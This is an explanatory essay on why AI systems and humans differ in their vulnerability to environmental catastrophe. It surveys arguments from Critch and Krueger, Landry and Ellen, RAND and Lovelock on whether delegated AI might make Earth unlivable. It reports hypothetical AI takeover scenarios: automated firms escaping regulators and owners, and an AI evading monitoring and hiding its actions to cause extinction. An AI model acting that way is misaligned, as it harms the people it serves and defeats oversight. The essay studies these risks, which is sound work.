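# Asymmetric vulnerability of AI systems and humans to environmental and catastrophic harm

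## What the asymmetry is and why it matters when authority is delegated

Applied to AI, asymmetric vulnerability is the difference between what people need to live and what AI systems need to run. People need oxygen, food, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, while AI systems need electricity, cooling, chips and maintenance. An operator can also restore a lost AI system from a copy. The difference matters little while AI systems only advise the people who make decisions that shape the physical world. It matters more once people delegate those decisions to AI systems, because a result that people cannot survive may leave those systems unharmed.

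Landowners and planners already decide how much farmland to convert to power generation. *Impacts of agrisolar co-location on the food–energy–water nexus and economic security* (Stid, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) examines 925 solar arrays built on farmland in California's Central Valley between 2008 and 2018. The arrays cover 3,930 hectares, about 0.1 percent of the valley's active farmland. The study estimates that, over a 25-year working life, the conversion gives up enough food for about 86,000 people and yields enough electricity for about 466,000 households, or roughly 22 people's food and 119 households' electricity per hectare. Landowners mostly gained financially, and Stid and colleagues note that when one region grows less, higher prices can increase production in another. Protecting farmland also limits solar development. *Beyond Prime Farmland* (2025) cites findings that bans on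 building on prime farmland and intact grassland cut the potential solar capacity of the western United States by 40 to 62 percent.

Suppose the authorities in such a valley let an AI system make the choice, instruct it to meet the demand for power at the lowest cost, and authorize it to lease land and order panels. A human official who converts too much land still has to eat and still breathes the dust that blows off the abandoned fields. The AI system doesn't eat or breathe, and its servers may even run on power from the panels that replaced the crop.

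The official's own exposure to one bad decision in one valley is probably small. Someone on a good salary can buy food from elsewhere, and plenty of officials have made decisions whose harm fell on other people. But the official's exposure grows with the damage. Nobody can buy a way out of an atmosphere that people cannot breathe, so in a large enough catastrophe the official depends on the same conditions as everyone else, while the AI system may not.

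### What people hand over

An AI delegate is an AI system to which people have given authority to make and carry out decisions about the physical world. A system that picks the fields and orders the panels is a delegate, but it would not be one if it only listed suitable fields for a planner to approve. This authority distinguishes a delegate from an AI agent, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as an AI that can plan towards goals and interact with its environment with little to no human oversight.

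The term "delegation" comes from law. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which deals with access control for AI agents, starts from the transfer of duties in contract law and treats delegation as a relation between a human delegator and an agent, the delegate. People can make the grant of authority conditional, set a date for it to expire, or require several people to approve it. The delegate may also pass parts of its authority to other agents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes the whole relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, partly so that its arguments do not depend on an AI system having a "perspective". The asymmetry, as in the farmland case, also holds whether or not the delegate has any inner life.

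When people delegate a task to someone whose motivations differ from their own, they face the principal-agent problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this problem to AI. It says that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that an agent can still do damage when its designers give it an incomplete objective. The paper does not discuss how a human agent's own physical vulnerability can limit the damage. A dishonest manager of a water company may still drink the water, which sets some limit on how bad the manager can let it become. An AI delegate doesn't drink the water, so any limit has to come from its objective, its dependence on people, or outside controls.

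Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter checks on tasks whose effects nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, a deleted database or an email to an outside party. A delegate with authority over the physical world can have far more lasting effects than these. Workers can remove panels from a field, but an emptied aquifer may not refill within a lifetime. Tomašev and colleagues also warn about long chains of delegation, in which each agent carries out acceptable-looking instructions without scrutiny and passes on a small mismatch with what people wanted. In the valley, one agent might set the target for power, another choose the fields and a third buy the equipment, and the instructions of all three might leave out food.

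### Needs, exposure and recovery

The asymmetry has three parts, and an AI system can differ from a person in one of them without differing much in the others.

**Needs** are what humans and AI systems each must have to keep working. Critch and Krueger list some of the human ones: oxygen in the atmosphere, liquid water, complex digestible food, tolerable air pressure, temperature and radiation, and the absence of many compounds that would be noxious to breathe or drink. A large enough change in any of these would be fatal. Habitability is the full set of such physical, chemical and biological conditions under which people can live without sealed life support. A valley where people can farm and breathe outdoors is habitable by this definition, but a crewed space station is not. Without the clause about life support, a delegate could ruin the open air, move the survivors into sealed buildings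 and still count the planet as habitable.

An AI system seems to have far fewer direct needs than a human, but it also depends indirectly on whatever keeps its human suppliers and maintainers alive. It does not need air to breathe, and engineers already build machines that work under the ocean and on Mars. It does need electricity and replacement parts, and the people who provide them need food and air. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that a machine civilisation in space "does not require Earth-like habitability", but accepts that for most of its early growth such a civilisation might depend strongly on Earth's economy for complex manufacturing, energy and equipment. An AI system may therefore have no direct need for a habitable Earth, but a large indirect need for one as long as machines cannot do these people's work.

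**Exposure** describes which events damage people and which damage the hardware an AI system runs on. A human-specific harm injures or kills people but leaves computing hardware working. For example, an airborne virus can kill a data centre's staff while every server keeps running. A shared harm threatens both people and hardware, as when a war burns cities and power stations together. AI systems can also be more exposed than people. A long power cut stops a data centre once its backup supply runs out, while most people in the surrounding town get through it with some discomfort.

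An environment can meet people's needs and still expose them to harm. During an epidemic, a city's air contains as much oxygen as usual, so a delegate that monitored only temperature, water and air quality could report good conditions while people were dying.

**Recovery** is whether anyone can restore what the event destroyed. Nobody can restore a dead person. Whether an AI system can be restored depends on its model weights, the stored numbers that define a trained model and that an operator can copy like any other file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes weights as parameters representing the strength of connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts step by step. RAND, an American research organisation, adds that these parameters encode the model's core capabilities. A backup on a disk in a vault is inactive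 but holds everything the model learned in training.

To act, a model has to be a running copy, which means a model loaded on powered hardware. The system ordering panels this afternoon is a running copy. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, already treats storing a model's weights differently from keeping the model running. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. Anthropic called this a low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but still runs it for paying users, and that it does not promise the same for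 every model.

Restoring a lost delegate therefore requires someone, or some other machine, to find an intact copy, load it onto suitable chips, and supply power and cooling. Even then, the restored model lacks the lost copy's unfinished work unless an operator saved that too. Still, the model has a very large advantage over a human being. As *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) observes, parameters can sit on many machines at once, so the end of one instance need not be the end of all of them.

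Whether a backup counts as the delegate's survival may depend on the delegate's goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which asks how the law should tell one AI agent from another, allows for agents whose goals refer only to themselves. If a running copy's goal is to keep itself running, a backup elsewhere does not serve that goal. If its goal is to keep the valley supplied with power, a second copy can take over without any loss to that goal. A delegate with this second kind of goal could accept risks to its own hardware that no human official would accept to their own body.

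Humanity as a whole can recover from harms that individual people cannot. A community that loses a tenth of its people can return to its former size over the following decades, but the people who died are still lost. A delegate that measured recovery only by population size would fail to count those deaths as a lasting harm.

### Cost and reason

The asymmetry raises two questions that people often conflate: whether the delegate would have its own reason to keep the Earth habitable, and which harms to people would leave it unaffected.

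A delegate can have a reason to keep part of the Earth habitable without having a reason to protect everyone who lives on it. A delegate that depends on a few thousand technicians, for example, has a reason to keep the air breathable and the food supply working, at least where the technicians live. But if its power plants poison the wells of a farming town several hundred kilometres away, and no technician comes from there, the harm may not affect the delegate at all.

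The reasons can be instrumental or final. An instrumental reason is a reason to protect something because it serves another goal, as when a delegate keeps a river cool because its data centre draws cooling water from it. A final reason is a reason to protect something for its own sake, so a delegate with a final reason would keep the river clean even if no machine used the water. Once engineers install a cooling system that doesn't need the river, only the final reason remains. An instrumental reason also covers only the properties that serve the other goal. Water can meet the temperature and purity requirements of cooling equipment and still be unfit for drinking or for fish.

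Fear of shutdown, if an AI delegate had anything like it, would be an instrumental reason to avoid harm. The delegate might spare the town's wells because people would otherwise switch it off. This reason is perhaps important for present systems, but it lasts only as long as people notice the damage and still have the power to act.

Saying that an AI system can allow harm at "no cost to itself" is therefore a claim about its needs, exposure and recovery. Saying that it has "no reason to care" is a much stronger claim. A doctor may work hard against a disease she cannot catch, and an old man with no children may leave money to look after a forest for centuries. Sharing a danger does not guarantee care either, since people pollute the air they breathe. Shared vulnerability gives a decision-maker one reason for restraint, and often a strong one.

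*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) disputes something close to this, claiming that AI systems will never develop meaningful ethical systems because they cannot know from personal experience what is at stake. A defender of that claim could say that the doctor is a poor counterexample, because she has been ill with something and can imagine the rest. That may be so, and perhaps no machine will understand suffering as a person does. But keeping a valley habitable requires only that the delegate reliably choose plans under which people can live there, and a system could conceivably do this without understanding anything from experience. Whether anyone can build such a system, and check that they have, is a separate, harder question.

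An AI system that bears none of the harm from a decision lacks a default reason to avoid that harm. Suppose that two sites would produce the same amount of power, one of them an orchard and the other stony ground, and that the orchard is slightly cheaper to build on because it is flat. A delegate whose objective counts only power and money chooses the orchard. It may have no ill will toward the people who eat the fruit, but its objective doesn't count the harm to them, so a small saving decides the matter. A human planner might make the same choice, but she needs food herself, which gives her at least one reason to spare the orchard that nobody had to supply. The delegate has such a reason only if somebody supplies it or if the delegate itself depends on people.

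One view is that nothing will protect the human habitat by default, because meeting a machine's needs does not protect it and, as Critch and Krueger put it in their human fragility argument, people could not survive most possible future states of the Earth. Others hold that machines also need a cool planet and the people on it. This position draws on the argument, summarised in *Why They Disagree* (2025), that AI systems cannot sustain or reproduce themselves without human infrastructure. A third view is that an AI system with delegated authority can protect what it does not need, provided that people make habitability one of its goals or hold it within limits that keep the Earth survivable.

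## The view that nothing in a machine's needs protects the human habitat

On this view, an AI delegate could make the Earth unlivable for humans without wanting to hurt anyone. It would need only the power to change the planet on a large scale and a goal that those changes served. People would survive if the changes happened to stay within what the human body can tolerate, but the machines' own needs would give them no reason to limit the changes in this way.

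### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger make the general case, which they call the human fragility argument. It starts from the fact that people can live only in a much narrower range of conditions than machines can work in, so a change that kills people may leave the machines that caused it working. They then suppose that someone deploys an AI system that changes the whole Earth in a way people cannot stop. The early changes might do little harm, but many kinds of change, if they accumulate, eventually push at least one condition outside the range that people can survive. Critch and Krueger conclude that such a system would probably make the Earth unsurvivable for people unless they had made an effort to prevent it.

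The argument depends on how many conditions humans need to survive. Critch and Krueger grant that any particular way of making Earth unsurvivable is unlikely, but hold that the chance of at least one occurring is much higher. They list seven conditions. If, for illustration, a system had an independent 10 percent chance of ruining each one, the chance that all seven held would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent, so people would be slightly more likely to die than to survive. The chances are probably not independent, however. Designers who took care over the air would probably take care over the water too, which makes it more likely that all seven hold.

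The argument applies only to AI systems that are "prepotent", a term Critch and Krueger define by two conditions. The system's effects on the Earth must be at least as great as humanity's so far, including those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse those effects, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. People might still be able to steer a prepotent system, since Critch and Krueger do not count altering its impact as stopping it. A system that picks solar sites in one valley is far from prepotent, because its owners can cancel the leases and remove the panels.

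A system can be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every field. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough: outperforming the world's scientists and engineers combined, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can respond, and persuading nations to give up control of their resources. They compare a system that copies itself this way to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host just by getting past its immune system. A system can also become prepotent after people have started using it, so a delegate with modest powers could become prepotent as people gave it more authority.

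### From possible Earths to probable ones

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that most possible states of the Earth would kill people to the claim that a given system would probably bring about one of them. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But engineers do not pick AI systems at random. Most ways of arranging a bridge's steel would produce a heap of scrap, but nobody can infer from this whether a particular bridge will stand, because an engineer chose its arrangement. Critch and Krueger accept much of this objection. They write that the risk depends on which systems people are likely to build, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety, but they do not say how much effort would be enough.

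However, design only controls the properties that designers think about. An engineer who designs a bridge to carry traffic may give no thought to the fish in the river below. Similarly, a delegate built to produce cheap power may have no reason to prefer a future with clean water to one without it. Counting possible states therefore still matters for anything that the objective omits and no outside rule protects.

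The Earth is habitable now, so a system that changes it slightly will almost always leave it habitable. The fragility argument therefore applies only to changes that are very large or that keep adding up, such as the heat released by an economy whose energy use never stops growing.

Critch and Krueger also cite two conflicting bodies of research on how people manage hazardous technology. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that catastrophic failures are to be expected in any system whose parts are complex and tightly linked. Research on highly reliable organisations suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident. But a prepotent system would have to stay safe indefinitely, and by definition people could not stop it if something began to go wrong. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take that risk instead of building a useful system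 that people can stop.

The fragility argument is a good reason to think that a very powerful system built for some other purpose will not automatically keep the Earth habitable for humans. It doesn't establish how likely a carefully built system would be to fail, and Critch and Krueger don't estimate that probability.

### Competition and the loss of farmland

The argument so far does not explain why machines would keep changing the Earth in a direction that harms people, but competition between firms might. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web", a group of automated companies that comes to supply all of its own needs.

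The story begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies without it fall behind because they make decisions more slowly, so nearly all adopt it. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything from raw materials and electricity. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and the group can operate without outside help. People enjoy very cheap goods. Regulators lose track of the firms because the firms have stopped using human-run banks, and competition law is no help because consumers seem better off than ever. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen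 then gradually run out.

Nobody in Critch's story wants to kill anyone. Its several versions differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and in whether banks disappear or automate themselves. In one, countries with strict rules fall behind and eventually loosen them. All the versions end the same way, and Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever people, firms or AI systems carry out each step. Competitive pressure sustains the process, because a firm that slows production to protect a river can lose its customers to a rival. Making a single delegate safe may therefore achieve little, so Critch wants people both to give AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce the pressure to produce.

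Critch explains the loss of control in detail but says very little about the loss of the habitat. Each version ends with the same statement about land, water and oxygen, and he doesn't describe what would consume the oxygen or how long this would take. The fastest version comes closest to a physical account, with automated organisations covering the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and leads to five more every day until its resources run out. Without shortages, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, so the supply of materials would soon limit growth. Factories built over farmland could explain how people lose their land, but not how they lose their oxygen.

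*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives the loss of food a clearer economic cause. It sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people by who, if anyone, intends that outcome. In one scenario where nobody does, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main producers and consumers, while people become a small minority of customers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pays better than farming it. Food supplies shrink, and fewer people can compete for what is left. In some regions, pollution that is toxic to people also rises because it does not affect machines. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other side effects.

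This scenario removes a protection that exists today. Stid and colleagues noted that higher prices can make up for a lost harvest, but this only works while hungry people have money. Once they lose their wages, they can no longer bid up the price of grain, and a landowner gets a better offer from a power company. The combined sales can leave people without food even if each one is legal and voluntary.

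Ordinary cost-saving could also increase pollution. A factory owner who leaves out a filter saves money, but may lose some of it through illness, lawsuits or lost sales if the workers and customers are people. If they are machines that the fumes don't damage, the owner keeps the saving. Toxic pollution harms humans specifically, so very few buyers in such an economy would pay to prevent it.

The scenario includes some violence, since machines kill people who turn to violent protest. It also depends on a series of political decisions, including letting robots vote and hold office. A government that still answered to people could keep enough farmland off the market to feed them. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as avoidable rather than as a forecast.

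### Whether automated firms would still serve their owners

Several commenters on Critch's 2021 post thought that the production web story left something unexplained. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why the firms would stop working for their shareholders. A firm that served its owners faithfully would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as much as it could. But it would then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted, which presumably includes food and air. If oxygen ran short, faithful AI systems would work as hard to secure it as they had to build factories. On this account, the firms in the story must already have stopped doing what their owners wanted, and the remedy is to align each system properly with the people it works for. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, raised much the same objection.

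Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He described a board of directors that regularly meets its automated chief executive to check the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up, even though the system may warn that its decisions will move away from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch concluded that research on how such companies and countries could bargain with one another deserves more attention.

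Christiano disagreed, calling it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He also doubted that competition would heavily punish concern for people. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99 percent of its income and another saves 95 percent, spending the rest on human welfare, the second investor's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, an investor could spend several percent of its income on people throughout that growth and remain a major owner.

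Another commenter argued that a few governments, above all those of the United States and China, have enough power to restrain companies and few enough rivals to reach an agreement. The commenter said honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. In 2021, Critch still personally estimated the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, though he said his estimate had fallen over the previous three years or so.

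Christiano's objection seems strong for oxygen and weaker for food. Unless shareholders live in sealed buildings, they can keep their own air breathable only by keeping everyone's air breathable. But a firm could feed a few thousand owners from a small area and cover the remaining farmland with solar panels. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots. Firms that served those owners perfectly could therefore preserve the atmosphere while most other people starved.

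A later reviewer, who thought highly of Critch's post, questioned its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may object to automation. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could answer most of these objections. Slower automation would give people more time to regulate, but would not by itself restore anyone's farmland or wages.

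### Machines that reshape their surroundings

Systems theorist Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has set out Landry's reasoning for AI safety researchers, argue that machines able to maintain themselves would eventually remake the Earth to suit machines, whatever goals people had given them. They call this "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the physical material the machines are made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, it concerns fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, which are populations of AI systems that could maintain, power and reproduce their hardware without human labour.

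The proposed process resembles natural selection. Machines that repair and replace their own parts will end up with parts that vary. Some parts will affect their surroundings in ways that help parts of the same kind last longer or multiply. For example, one type of pump might leak a chemical that poisons people but slows corrosion in nearby equipment. Equipment near those pumps would last longer, so the pumps would become more common, even though no AI system chose them for the leak. Over a long period, many such effects could produce surroundings that favour machines, with extreme temperatures, little oxygen or water, and toxic chemicals. Landry and Ellen believe that no control system could detect and correct enough of these effects to keep the Earth habitable.

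Under this theory, environmental change has a direction, whereas the fragility argument implies only that most large changes would be bad for people. The production web depends on rivalry between firms, but selection might operate even among the parts of a single AI system that had no rivals. A system whose actual goal was to protect people would face the same process, since the leaking pump spreads without anyone planning it. If Landry and Ellen are right, no amount of alignment work would be enough, and the only safe course is never to build such machines.

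There are good reasons to doubt that the process is inevitable. Selection requires variation, and engineers can compare every copy of a digital design with the original and reject any that differ. Landry and Ellen answer that the dangerous effects arise when hardware interacts with the outside world, so checking the design file would not reveal them. This is plausible for the pump, but an AI system that could run an entire industrial economy could presumably also test the water around its pumps.

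Machines have different needs from humans, but those needs do not necessarily require a different planet either. Making computer chips takes very high temperatures, and chips run best when cold, but factories and data centres already create these conditions indoors. Cooling a building costs far less than cooling the atmosphere, so selection for low cost would usually favour cooling the building. Pollution from these buildings seems a more serious danger than the possibility that machines would alter the climate to their own advantage.

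One critic of the theory suggested to Ellen that machines could use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen replied that a population of machines does not decide as one, and that any machines remaining on Earth would keep its resources and continue multiplying. The critic also observed that people can resist dangerous temptations for generations, and that a far more capable machine might resist them for longer than people would ever need. The critic thinks Landry and Ellen have described a practical difficulty, possibly a severe one, rather than a logical impossibility.

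The speed of the process also matters. People would have many chances to intervene if machines took a million years to make the Earth uninhabitable, but perhaps very few if they took fifty. Ecological models can at least make this reasoning more precise. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of risk from AI. Landry and Ellen's theory would be easier to judge if it included similar measures and an estimated rate of change.

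### Side effects, accidents and deliberate attacks

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". But an AI system that cared about people even slightly might leave them enough to live on if this required little sacrifice.

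Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, reported instead that none of the extinction scenarios his team examined could happen by accident. He described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change to kill everyone.

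The findings show how hard it would be to kill everyone. Vermeer's team judged that detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of diseases could perhaps kill nearly everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles.

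The team did find one way to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to the Scientific American article, a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth too hot for people to survive. That is less than the world's annual plastic production. The production web scenario has no comparable figure for oxygen loss, so these gases are a much more definite route from industrial activity to an unsurvivable Earth.

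Vermeer's conclusion about accidents depends on the kind of AI system his team imagined. The team assumed that the system, described in the article as a "superevil AI", was trying to cause extinction, and asked only whether it could succeed. They decided that it would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. To carry out the attack with greenhouse gases, for example, it would have to evade international monitoring.

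An AI delegate would not need to seize the factories, because people would already have given it control of them. If its objective was cheap production and the gases were a by-product, it might neither hide them nor aim to kill anyone. People or independent systems could still stop the damage if they monitored the air and had the authority to close the factories. Vermeer's team did not examine this kind of slow, permitted damage, so their results don't rule it out, but they do suggest that it would have to be very large, or continue for a long time, before it killed everyone.

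Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to the same research, arguing that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, so an AI system would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This weakens the objection that an attack would be too slow or too difficult. But the argument assumes that people have already lost control, and time doesn't give a system a reason to do harm. A long period matters for unintended damage mainly because small annual changes can add up.

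Extinction is also a very high threshold for judging whether the Earth remains habitable. Humanity could survive at the poles after fleeing the heat, or as a few thousand people in sealed shelters, while most of the planet was uninhabitable. Vermeer's results count against the idea that a single catastrophe would easily kill everyone, but they are much less reassuring about a delegate that allowed most of the Earth's farmland to disappear.

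The requirement that an AI system keep running without people also applies when nobody intends harm. The farmland scenario and the production web both assume that robots have taken over the mines, factories and power stations. If the power stations still needed human crews, famine among those crews would cut the machines' electricity long before the last people died.

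## The view that machines also need a cool planet and the people on it

Data centres need electricity from power stations that people run, and a hot enough planet would destroy both facilities. Some writers infer from facts like these that AI systems would protect people out of self-interest. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, thought that electronic beings would preserve living things because living things keep the Earth cool. An independent, economic argument is that machines would fail without the workers who power, repair and replace them.

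### How living things cool the Earth

Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. The hypothesis is that living things, air, oceans and rocks form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (July 2019), he added AI to this account. In an extract in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he predicts that today's AI will give rise to beings that improve and copy themselves and think roughly 10,000 times faster than people. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh.

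Lovelock's argument starts with the Sun, which grows brighter as it turns hydrogen into helium. According to *Our Cyborg Progeny* in the London Review of Books, he put the increase at 20 percent over the last 3.5 billion years. That alone should have heated the Earth's surface to 50 °C and set off a runaway greenhouse effect. But the Earth stayed cool enough for life, which Lovelock attributed to living things.

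Plants and algae do part of this cooling by taking heat-trapping carbon dioxide out of the air. Much of the carbon returns when they rot, but some stays out of the air for far longer. Certain sea algae build shells of calcium carbonate, which pile up after the algae die and harden into chalk and limestone. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock points to the chalk cliffs at Beachy Head in southern England as one such store. He thought the Earth would now be as hot and dead as Venus if the carbon in these rocks had returned to the air in geologically recent times.

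Living things also cool their surroundings by evaporating water. NZ Herald reports Lovelock's observation that a conifer stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day because water evaporates from the tree. The vapour carries heat upwards and releases it when it condenses, at a height where heat escapes to space more easily. But water vapour also traps heat. Lovelock feared that if the surface of the sea reached about 40 °C, the heating would reinforce itself, as the extra vapour warmed the sea and the warmer sea gave off more vapour.

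Scientists have disputed how much of this amounts to regulation. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with black and white daisies under a brightening sun. Black daisies absorb heat and spread while the planet is cold. White ones reflect heat and take over as the planet warms, so the temperature stays fairly steady without any planning. The London Review of Books notes that Watson later doubted whether a living planet must regulate its climate in this way, and that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia "a metaphor, not a mechanism".

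Much of this criticism does not undermine Lovelock's argument about machines. The argument depends only on living things having a large cooling effect now, a weaker claim than that they always keep a planet habitable. If the cooling is a lucky by-product of evolution, machines would have even more reason to protect it, since nothing guarantees that it will continue.

### The shared limit of 50 °C

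Lovelock argues that electronic beings on Earth would need a cool planet, and that organic life keeps it cool. In his text in Peter Fisk, he therefore concludes that they would be "obliged to join us in the project to keep the planet cool". Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, expected no war between people and machines, because each would need the other.

Lovelock also claimed that organic and electronic life on Earth have almost the same upper temperature limit, close to 50 °C. He allowed that electronic life could in theory stand perhaps 200 °C, but thought that an ocean planet above 50 °C becomes too corrosive for anything to last. Elsewhere he put the limit at 47 °C and wrote that if runaway heating continued past it, the surface could fill with supercritical steam, a state between liquid and gas that dissolves rock.

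The claim seems to mix two kinds of temperature. When Lovelock calls 47 °C just about liveable for people and mentions Baghdad, he means a very hot day in one city. When he calls it the limit for machines, he means the average for the whole Earth, which he puts at about 15 °C today. A planet that averaged 40 °C would still be below his limit for machines, but ordinary summer heat would kill people over much of the land. Careful machines would presumably stop the warming earlier, since he suggests that an average of 30 °C might start runaway warming. Even so, by his figures the Earth could warm by more than ten degrees before machines were in danger, and people would have lost much of their habitat by then.

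*Substrate Needs Convergence* described a process in which machines remake their surroundings to suit themselves. A related post, *The convergent dynamic we missed*, denies that machines' needs match people's at all, because people need roughly room temperature at every stage of life, whereas artificial hardware needs different conditions to be assembled and maintained. Lovelock could accept this and still say that neither people nor machines can use a planet covered in steam, but then they share only an interest in avoiding the most extreme heat.

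### A cool Earth without people

Lovelock wrote that people need not be afraid because, "initially at least", cyborgs will need the whole organic world to regulate the climate, but he did not expect this need to last. In the extract that Peter Fisk reprints, Lovelock calls oxygen a nuisance to cyborgs, says Earth has far too much water for their comfort, and predicts that organic Gaia will probably die. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, by the science journalist Corey Powell, describes one way this could happen. The cyborgs might replace green plants with devices that turn sunlight into electricity, after which oxygen levels would plummet and the blue sky would turn brown.

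Lovelock therefore forecast an alliance followed by something close to the outcome that Critch and Krueger feared. He accepted this calmly, and imagined that the cyborgs would grieve for people no more than people grieve for their ancestor species. Readers who want the Earth to stay habitable can take little comfort from the alliance, because he never said how long it would last.

Even while cyborgs and people are allied, plants and algae do most of the cooling. When BBC Science Focus asked James Lovelock why cyborgs would need people, he answered that plants have to be there to capture sunlight, and that people contribute more "on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". That answer is odd, because he expected cyborgs to become millions of times more intelligent than people. The London Review of Books also objects that it is "not at all clear" that Gaia needs humans to control the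 climate.

People may even make it harder to keep the planet cool. Lovelock attributes about half of the rise in carbon dioxide since the last ice age to fossil fuels, and he told another interviewer that part of the problem was that there are too many people. A delegate whose only goal was a cooler planet could turn wheat fields back into forest, which might draw down more carbon but would leave people with less food. Lovelock suggested that cyborgs might keep people for pleasure, much as Londoners visit the plants at Kew Gardens. That would preserve the species, but it could be done with a small population in a few well-kept enclosures.

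Plants can also live where people cannot. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) reports research that sets the upper temperature limit for land plants at about 65 °C (338 kelvin), because one grass survives at that temperature on geothermally heated ground with the help of a fungus. The research suggests that complex land life might last until the Earth enters a moist or runaway greenhouse state. If so, life on Earth could keep drawing down carbon dioxide long after the planet is too hot for people.

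A delegate might not need plants for cooling either. Lovelock expected electronic beings to be good at geoengineering, and suggested they might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors to reflect sunlight. Mirrors break, get dirty and have to be manufactured, whereas algae reproduce on their own. Mirrors also don't remove carbon dioxide from the air. Machines might therefore use plants and mirrors together for a long time, but every improvement in mirrors would weaken the reason to keep the plants. Mirrors laid over farmland would also take food from people, as solar panels do, and enough of them could end farming even while keeping the planet cool.

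### How soon the heat would matter

The Sun is brightening so slowly that Lovelock thought Earth would suit organic life for several hundred million more years, barring a planetary catastrophe. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, a Discover magazine interview, Powell asked him whether even cyborgs would be unable to survive the Sun's heating. Lovelock replied that time would feel much longer to them, and that they "may not worry" about so distant a future. If they thought 10,000 times faster than people, 300 million years would feel like 3 trillion. An AI assigned to supply a valley with cheap power for the 25-year life of its solar panels would have no reason to consider the Sun's old age.

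Lovelock's better reason for urgency was that a volcanic eruption or an asteroid could kill much of the life that removes carbon dioxide, and an already warm planet would be less able to recover. He thought people should cool the Earth now for this reason, although he considered an average temperature of 47 °C very unlikely in the imaginable future. A long-lived population of machines might take the same precaution.

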